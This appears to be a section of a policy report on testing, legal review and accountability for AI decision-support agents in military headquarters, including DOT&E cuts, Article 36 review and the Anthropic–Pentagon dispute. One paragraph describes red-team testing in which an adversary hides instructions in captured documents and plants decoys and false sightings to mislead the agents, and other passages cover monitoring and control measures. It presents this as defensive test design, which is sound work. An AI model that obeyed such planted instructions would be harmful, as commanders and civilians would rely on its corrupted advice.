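Replaying old operations is an inexpensive way to start. Testers feed the system the recorded messages, video and positions from an exercise, in the original order, and compare its reports with what the umpires know happened. They can then change one thing, such as the model, and rerun the exercise. But a replay includes only the sources that were recorded, and the enemy does not react when the system recommends a different move. Testers should also choose exercises that nobody has written about publicly, because a language model's training data may include accounts of the others.

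Next the testers plant errors. They might change a march time from 45 minutes to 25 as one agent passes it to another, and see whether the next agent, a checking program, or the executive officer notices. Richard and colleagues suggest choosing the errors from a catalogue by Cemri and colleagues (2025), which lists 14 ways groups of agents fail. Without such a list, testers tend to plant the errors they already expect.

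To test how the system handles deceptive inputs, a separate team plays the enemy. It hides instructions in captured documents, builds decoys that appear real on several sensors, and spreads false sightings through public channels. The team should be shown the system's defences and get several attempts, because attacks tailored to a defence succeed far more often than standard ones.

In the network tests, testers cut some feeds, delay others and make one repeat old data. They then restore a link so that two hours of reports arrive at once. They measure how accurate the picture stays and whether the system alerts officers to the information it has lost.

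Good software can still work poorly with its users. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* gives the example of Air Combat Evolution, a US research programme in which an AI system flew in simulated dogfights and test pilots could override it. The pilots often intervened too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. In a headquarters, users may instead intervene too late or not at all because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much.

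DASH 3 compared software-generated plans with human ones, but a commander needs to know whether officers decide better with the software than without it. A trial to test this would randomly assign human staffs to work with or without the AI staff, on the same problems and with the same time limit. Judges would mark the final decisions without knowing which staff had made them. The trial should also include some deliberately wrong AI recommendations.

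### Staged fielding, monitoring and expiry

At first, the AI staff can run beside the human one, with its recommendations hidden until the commander has decided. This gives evidence from real operations at little risk, though it takes some of the human staff's time. If the results are good enough, officers can let it search and summarise, then draft orders, and finally recommend courses of action. One brigade should go through these stages before ten do. The testers need to set the required results beforehand, or a unit that has grown used to the software will find reasons to keep using it.

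Once officers rely on the system, complaints will not reveal omissions that nobody notices. Suppose reviewers check 50 randomly chosen recommendations a day. At a failure rate of 1%, they will find three or four failures a week. If the rate rises to 4%, they will find about 14, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. At ten minutes each, the checks take more than eight person-hours a day.

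Giving the fielded system and a frozen copy of the approved version the same sample of live questions helps testers find out why behaviour has changed. If the answers differ, the cause is probably a change in the fielded system's memory or tools, although the new answers may be better because the system has learned something about the enemy. The copy also gives testers a fixed reference for detecting a slow decline, which monitors can miss if they keep updating the baseline for normal behaviour.

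Approval should also expire on a set date unless a named person renews it on new evidence. Some events should end it sooner, including a new model, a new tool, an additional agent, a move to another region, or a failure rate above the agreed limit. Other industries offer precedents. Nuclear power stations undergo periodic safety reviews, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers get certain changes approved in advance, so that these don't require a new application.

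Nobody knows how often an AI staff should be retested. The Federation of American Scientists notes that there is no consensus on the interval for deployed models, and Richard and colleagues list as an open question how much change should trigger a new review. If an approval lapsed during a battle, the brigade would lose its staff software. Renewals should therefore fall due well before approvals expire, and a commander might be allowed one short written extension.

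### What Britain, NATO and the United States require

Britain has the most explicit published rules of the three. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) applies to AI for decision support and names course-of-action development as an example. Teams must test a system across its intended operating conditions, including realistic extreme cases, and demonstrate that it behaves safely outside them. After an update, they must test both old and new behaviour. They must also monitor the system in use and, if it goes outside acceptable bounds, withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

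Other provisions are weaker. An expert "should" check the output when AI supports important or risky decisions, and teams monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", which each programme has to work out for itself. Teams may also depart from requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the added risk. The directive exempts common office tools when the resulting material is low-risk, so an officer who uses one to draft an intelligence report would have to recognise the risk before the rules applied. Documents made with AI must also say so, and this rule covers that case better.

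The directive also lets teams argue that an AI system is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. This standard is sensible because human staffs already make mistakes, but applying it requires measuring how often they do, and few published trials report that rate.

The Military Aviation Authority (2025), Britain's safety regulator for military flying, wrote in a notice that differences between AI and ordinary software may create safety risks that are "difficult to quantify". The only solution it could prescribe so far was to design the surrounding system to contain failures.

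British testing capacity is also still growing. In 2022 the ministry began a programme to modernise testing, and its main technical and commercial foundations are due by the early 2030s, according to a parliamentary answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Defence*. Future funding depends on the Defence Investment Plan. Under newer guidance summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, suppliers should treat assurance as a repeated cycle of evidence, testing and monitoring.

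In 2021, NATO adopted principles for responsible AI that include testing and assurance throughout a system's life. In November 2024, according to the UK Ministry of Defence, the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a certification standard to put such principles into practice. Members already share a version of Maven, so with a common standard they would not each have to assess the same system separately.

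The US Department of War has promised rigorous testing of Agent Network, but its launch announcement specifies no test, threshold or date. Kapusta and colleagues propose that developers reassess a system at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear, but they leave each programme to define acceptable performance. The Federation of American Scientists writes that the Pentagon lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, and that existing efforts are often ad hoc or led by vendors. Its main example is a pilot with Scale AI, which also sells planning agents to the Pentagon and so has an interest in what the benchmarks measure.

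### The Pentagon's independent test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether American weapons work under realistic conditions, independently of the services that buy them. By law, the office covers major acquisition programmes, which are those above certain cost thresholds and any others that the director or the defence secretary designates, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (2025). Cost is a poor guide to which AI staffs need independent testing, because even an inexpensive agent can influence a decision with serious consequences.

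On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its own staff from about 94 to 46. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) reports that the order also removed most of its contract staff, between 100 and 200 people. That left the office with fewer than 50 people, down from roughly 200 to 300 including contractors. Hegseth put the saving at $300 million a year.

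A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. That averages nearly four programmes for each of the 46 people, including those who do no oversight. The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had received more work, or work in unfamiliar fields, and that the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. A halted support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

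The same staff feared that the services might use the "middle tier", a faster route for buying equipment, to avoid some testing requirements. In June 2026 the office was still analysing whether it had enough people for its workload. GAO's findings concern weapons in general, but AI staffs add to the problem because they need specialists whom technology companies also want, and because their testing continues as long as they are in use.

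### The cost of slow testing

Hegseth's case for the cuts was partly about speed. In a memo quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he wrote that redundant functions were affecting the department's ability to deploy "the best systems to the warfighter" rapidly and effectively. British officials feel the same pressure. Andrew Caldwell, who heads testing at the UK defence ministry, told a workshop at the arms fair DSEI that the war in Ukraine may leave weeks or months, not years, to bring a technology into service.

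Fielding equipment late can get troops killed. Marines in Iraq urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles in 2005, but the Pentagon did not make them its top buying priority until 2007. In the meantime, roadside bombs killed many soldiers in lighter vehicles. Testing was not the main cause of that delay. When the Pentagon did hurry, it built, tested and fielded the vehicles at the same time.

Critics of the 2025 cuts reply that skipping tests also gets people killed. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter that the cuts "will cost service members' lives" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), and the Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that the money spent on faulty weapons will far exceed the savings. History also supports their view. American submarines entered the Second World War with a torpedo that the Navy had barely tested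 with live warheads. It ran about ten feet too deep and its detonators often failed, and the Navy did not finish correcting the faults until late 1943.

Whether it is more dangerous to delay a system for testing or to field it untested depends on the system. Suppose a tool that warns convoys of ambushes would save two lives a month. Delaying it for a six-month test would then lead to 12 deaths. If there is a one-in-five chance that the test would find a fault that would otherwise kill 100 people, skipping the test would cause 20 deaths on average, and the army should test first. If the fault would kill only 30, skipping the test would cause six deaths on average, and the army should field the tool now. AI staffs tend to resemble the first case, because one faulty update can reach every headquarters that uses the software.

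The choice between fielding early and testing first is also less stark for an AI staff than for a torpedo, because a brigade can field an AI staff in stages. This shortens the wait and still tests the system, but people must design the comparisons, review the samples and decide when to stop. The Pentagon's test office now has fewer people to check that the services do this properly.

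## Legal duties, responsibility and policy limits

The law of armed conflict places duties on people and states, not on software. No treaty deals specifically with AI that advises commanders, so the older rules apply. Most of them are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. The United States and Israel have not joined, but both accept that the basic rules on attacks bind them as customary law, which consists of practices that states follow consistently because they believe the law requires them.

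### A strike approved on an old record

In the earlier example of the warehouse across the river, the database still lists the building as an ammunition store. That record is two years old. The enemy has since moved the ammunition out, and sixty families now live there. An aid organisation reported the families last month, but an agent's search missed the message, and the commander reads in the agent's summary that no civilians are inside.

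The duty of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and its destruction would bring a definite advantage at the time. The warehouse met this test two years ago but no longer does. The protocol requires commanders to treat a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school, as civilian when its use is in doubt. Since 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual has applied a similar presumption to every person and object unless the available information indicates a military objective. The old record does indicate one, so the presumption protects the families only if someone notices the record's date.

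If some ammunition were still there, the warehouse would remain a military objective, and the duty of proportionality would forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm were "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can estimate how many people are within the blast area, but it cannot calculate how many deaths would be excessive, because the law provides no formula for weighing lives against ammunition. It can also mislead the commander by reporting zero people in the area. If the staff saw a one-in-ten chance that 240 people had moved in, and the bomb would kill everyone inside, the expected number of deaths would be 24. The law does not prescribe this calculation, but it shows why relying on an unchecked estimate of zero is unsafe.

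The old record bears most directly on the duty to take precautions. Article 57 of the protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. A corps that can wait an hour can send a drone. If it has only ten minutes, a drone flight may not be feasible, but it can still open the record and read its date. The commander must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian.

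The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a mandate from states to assist victims of war and promote international humanitarian law. In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC accepts that decision-support systems can help commanders spare civilians. But it insists that a person must decide whether an attack is lawful, and that AI output must never be the sole basis for the decision. Users must check the output against all other reasonably available intelligence. They can easily appear to follow this rule without making an independent check, because a summary, a map symbol and a target file may all come from the same old record.

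Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty to verify begins long before an officer sees a recommendation, when an army decides which classes of people or objects are lawful targets, how to sort individuals into those classes, and which features to sort them by. For example, an army could forbid its software to classify any building from a record more than 90 days old, which would protect civilians even when the final reviewer is in a hurry.

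Israel has argued that lawyers should assess the whole targeting process, in which it says officers verify targets just as they would without AI. A later check can prevent a bad recommendation from doing harm, but only if the check uses different evidence and allows enough time. Whether the checks in Gaza met either condition is disputed.

### Does legal review cover decision support?

Article 36 of the protocol applies before a war as well as during one. A state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can reject it or attach conditions to its use.

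The dispute over whether decision-support systems require legal review under Article 36 is largely about what counts as a "means" of warfare. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) uses a common definition, under which a means is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. By this definition, Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems require review even though officers make the final decisions, but terrain-mapping software does not. The ICRC says states must review decision support that forms part of a weapon system or of the process in which they expect to use one. It also recommends, at least as good practice, reviewing all AI involved in military decisions to use force or detain people.

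The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. It does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law. A US Army regulation of 1979, which Buchan quotes, limits a weapon system to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". Applied to four kinds of software, the three positions give roughly these results:

| Software | Buchan's reading | ICRC's position | US practice |
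|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software built into a missile | Review | Review | Review as part of the missile |
| Software that recommends targets to officers | Review | Review | Probably no review |
| General search agent that also summarises target files | Review if staff use it for targeting | Review if staff use it for targeting | Probably no review |
| Terrain map | No review | Good practice if it informs decisions to use force | No review |

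The search agent is the hardest case because its use can change without a lawyer knowing. Its developers may have intended it for supply reports, but an officer can use it for targeting by asking a different question.

Opponents of a broad reading can point out that telephones and spreadsheets also contribute to targeting, and that no rule of law prohibits advice. But a review can set conditions instead of imposing a ban. Buchan suggests limiting AI to stable, predictable environments, for example, and a reviewer could also require a recent image for every building. There is therefore a good case for reviewing software that recommends targets, though a weaker one for reviewing every office tool.

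Lawyers also disagree about when a changed system counts as new. Buchan would require another review after a material change but rejects continuous review. The ICRC wants the review updated whenever a state uses the system in a new way or alters its function or effects. Replacing the language model could meet either test, but a gradual buildup of wrong notes in an agent's memory might not, because nobody decided to modify the agent.

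Few states appear to conduct these reviews. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to do so, which is under 12% of the treaty's parties. Because most reviews are secret, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a particular system has been reviewed.

### Who answers for the mistake

If the strike on the warehouse kills families, the officer who approved it has not necessarily committed a crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Israel has joined, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and an honest mistake about the facts can be a defence. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was also enough. So it would matter a great deal whether the officer saw and dismissed a warning about the record's age.

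Courts judge such decisions by what the officer could reasonably have known at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. An officer misled by a fluent AI summary could raise a similar defence. A prosecutor would reply that the officer could easily have opened the original record and seen its date.

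A superior is criminally responsible for subordinates' war crimes if the superior knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, so it does not apply if the approving officer made an honest mistake. The superior may still have breached their own duty to take precautions, for example by demanding 1,000 targets in two days or by fielding software known to hide the age of records.

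A state is responsible for what its forces do, whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime, and it must pay compensation for violations. Victims can rarely claim it in court. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

Developers are the hardest to hold liable, at least in the United States. Families of the airliner's passengers sued the government and the companies that had helped to build the ship's combat system. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both because they arose from combat. A developer who knowingly helped to commit a war crime could face prosecution, but choosing a search setting badly is very different from knowingly helping to commit a crime.

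### Testing the responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody has enough control over their behaviour to deserve the blame for it. In the warehouse case, the commander did not know about the families, the developers could not have foreseen that search, and a court cannot punish software.

The reply is that existing duties already cover a commander who cannot tell how old the evidence is. The commander must find out or hold fire, and choosing to rely on an opaque tool is itself a decision covered by those duties. The ICRC likewise says that the duty to comply with the law falls on the people using a system, not on the system. This argument is stronger for decision support than for autonomous weapons, because with decision support a person always approves the specific target.

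Knowing who has the legal duty does not settle whether anyone will be punished. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew believed they were firing at another building. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that the attack on a hospital was unintentional. The gap in criminal liability for honest mistakes therefore existed without AI, but AI could widen it by making such mistakes more common and easier to excuse.

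AI also spreads the causes of a mistake among more people. An analyst failed to update the warehouse record, a developer limited the search to ten results, a general set the deadline, and a captain approved the file. None of them may have been reckless. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the opposite danger, in which the person closest to the machine takes the blame for failures that others built into it. Punishing the captain would give people someone to blame but wouldn't change the search limit or the deadline.

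Existing command duties are enough only if an army specifies beforehand who must keep the record current, who accepts the software's known error rate, and who may shorten a review. Otherwise, investigators have to work out these responsibilities after people have died.

### American, British and NATO policy

The main American policy on human control of force is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so an AI staff running on a headquarters server appears to fall outside it.

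Whether the directive covers a piece of software depends more on the system it is part of than on what it does. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that find possible targets and point them out to an operator. The same functions could be covered in a missile launcher but not in the Maven Smart System. If the Pentagon extended the directive to decision support, commanders would gain a right to data sources that they can understand and audit, which would help when a record is out of date. They would not necessarily gain a senior review, which the directive requires only for certain autonomous weapons.

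*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) challenges the assumption behind such boundaries that decision support is benign because it merely assists people. The American boundary may change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum ordered the department to review and update the directive within 90 days.

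Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first. It made Agent Network one of seven leading projects and set a goal of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to repeat tests whenever a model changes. It also stated that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. The law of war still applies, and the department's 2020 AI principles call for traceable AI and for personnel to remain responsible for its use.

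Britain's 2024 directive on military AI explicitly covers decision support, and British policy has required clearly established human responsibility for AI-enabled systems since 2022. On paper, Britain also reviews weapons more often. In a statement quoted by Buchan, it promises further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. NATO's 2021 principles also call for human responsibility and traceability, but they are political commitments that each member applies through its own rules.

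### The Red Cross, the United Nations and the summits

The ICRC's recommendations are the most specific of the international proposals on decision support. It recommends that users be able to see how current the underlying data are and to challenge the output. Armed forces should slow down at certain points in planning, a practice soldiers call tactical patience. After each use, they should examine the software's reliability and how people responded to it, and suspend the system if they find a serious fault. The ICRC would also completely exclude AI decision support from nuclear command and control and from producing recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people autonomously.

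These recommendations do not bind states, and the ICRC calls them preliminary. It asks for a new treaty on autonomous weapons but not on decision support, where it relies mainly on existing law, with new rules where necessary. This approach accepts that commanders may lawfully use such tools, but leaves each armed force to decide how much checking is enough.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views. The ICRC wrote its submission in response. The resolution did not create inspectors or require states to disclose which systems they use.

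A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost support from the largest powers. The United States and China both endorsed a call to action at The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the 2024 Seoul document. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. A 2023 political declaration led by the United States covers decision support, but it is also voluntary.

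### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the main dispute over limits on American military AI concerned Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, the company had loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans".

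Hegseth's January strategy directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

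The Pentagon argues that Congress, the courts and the chain of command decide what the armed forces may do, and that a private company should not add its own prohibitions. It also argues that commanders need to know their software will work in a war, whatever the supplier thinks an ambiguous contract allows. Anthropic argues that a company may decide what it sells and for which uses, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. It also considered current AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The designation went further than ending a contract, because it barred other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

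The department relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as finding that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised functions. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the second allows the Pentagon to exclude Claude.

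On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also says it did not get the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request still appeared undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

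Other companies have supplied the Pentagon in the meantime, including the eight it announced in May for its classified networks. OpenAI has described human responsibility for the use of force as one of its main safety principles. It relies partly on classifiers, programs that screen how people use its models. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* cites a source who told The Verge that the classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack, and that OpenAI could not use them to block an action the government had determined to be legal. The full contract is not public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the company does not "get to make operational decisions".

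The dispute suggests that a supplier is a weak check on how armed forces use AI. A refusal matters less when competitors will sell a similar model, and a company often cannot see what happens on a classified network. Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, also left most staff work untouched. For example, they did not cover a summary that leads a human officer to bomb a warehouse. Companies can still draw public attention to a use they consider dangerous, as Anthropic did, but voters cannot remove a company's directors if they set poor limits.

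The case also shows how much armed forces depend on suppliers. The American military reportedly used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran, which began two days after Anthropic's refusal. The order to remove Claude allowed until early September, presumably because replacing a model inside working systems takes time. Armed forces can reduce this dependence by keeping a second tested model ready and installing only updates they have examined. Both measures cost money, and the second model will give different advice from the first.

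### What the United States and China agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the talks on 20 November. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, and he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. In *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, Faisal (2026) quotes him as saying, "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI. Bessent added that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

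These words come from a television interview. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's own account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but this general principle does not specify who must approve what. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observed that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

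The two countries had made a narrower commitment in 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment covers far more decisions but is harder to apply. Nobody has defined a "major" action, and "involved" could describe an officer who studies the evidence for an hour or for ten seconds. American officers were involved in the planned boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026, which was based on a false AI-assisted report. A written text that covers advice as well as autonomous action would be a useful next step, as would a channel through which either side could quickly question the other's intelligence.

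### Logs, disclosure and investigation

Most proposals for holding armed forces to these duties come down to four safeguards. They would reveal different things about the warehouse strike:

| Safeguard | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | The record's age, warnings on the screen, the model version, and who approved the strike and when | Shows that an officer opened a file, not that the officer read it |
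| Public disclosure | Which systems the army uses, under what rules, and how many civilians its strikes harmed | Secrecy; totals can hide the cause of a single mistake |
| Independent investigation | Why nobody updated the record and who set the deadline | Needs access to secret files and witnesses, and takes months |
| Legislative oversight | Whether the same fault recurs, and whether the law or budget should change | Depends on what the government hands over |

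The log comes first because the other three rely on it. It has to preserve what the officer saw, since the database may change before anyone investigates. It should also list the reports that the agent found but left out. People outside the targeting staff should hold a copy, or those under investigation could edit the evidence.

*AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty rule, calls for traceability and for states to disclose their AI targeting functions and any resulting harm. It would also bar armed forces from making AI the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. Armed forces object that disclosure helps the enemy. That is a good reason to withhold detection thresholds and target lists, but a weak one for withholding totals. If inspectors drew 100 files at random from 1,000 strikes and found that 20 relied on records more than a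 year old, they could report that probably between 13% and 29% of all the strikes did, without identifying any target.

The ICRC's after-action reviews would find faults faster than an outside inquiry, because the users conduct them and can suspend the software at once. But users have little reason to record their own lapses. An investigator from outside the chain of command is better placed to ask whether a general's deadline left no time for a proper check.

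Legislators have more power to compel than campaign groups do, but they often learn of problems late. Congress held its hearing on AI targeting more than six months after the Minab strike. Its control of the budget is a stronger tool than hearings. Congress moved to withhold part of the funding for the Army's new command network, and it could do the same with Maven until inspectors receive complete decision logs.
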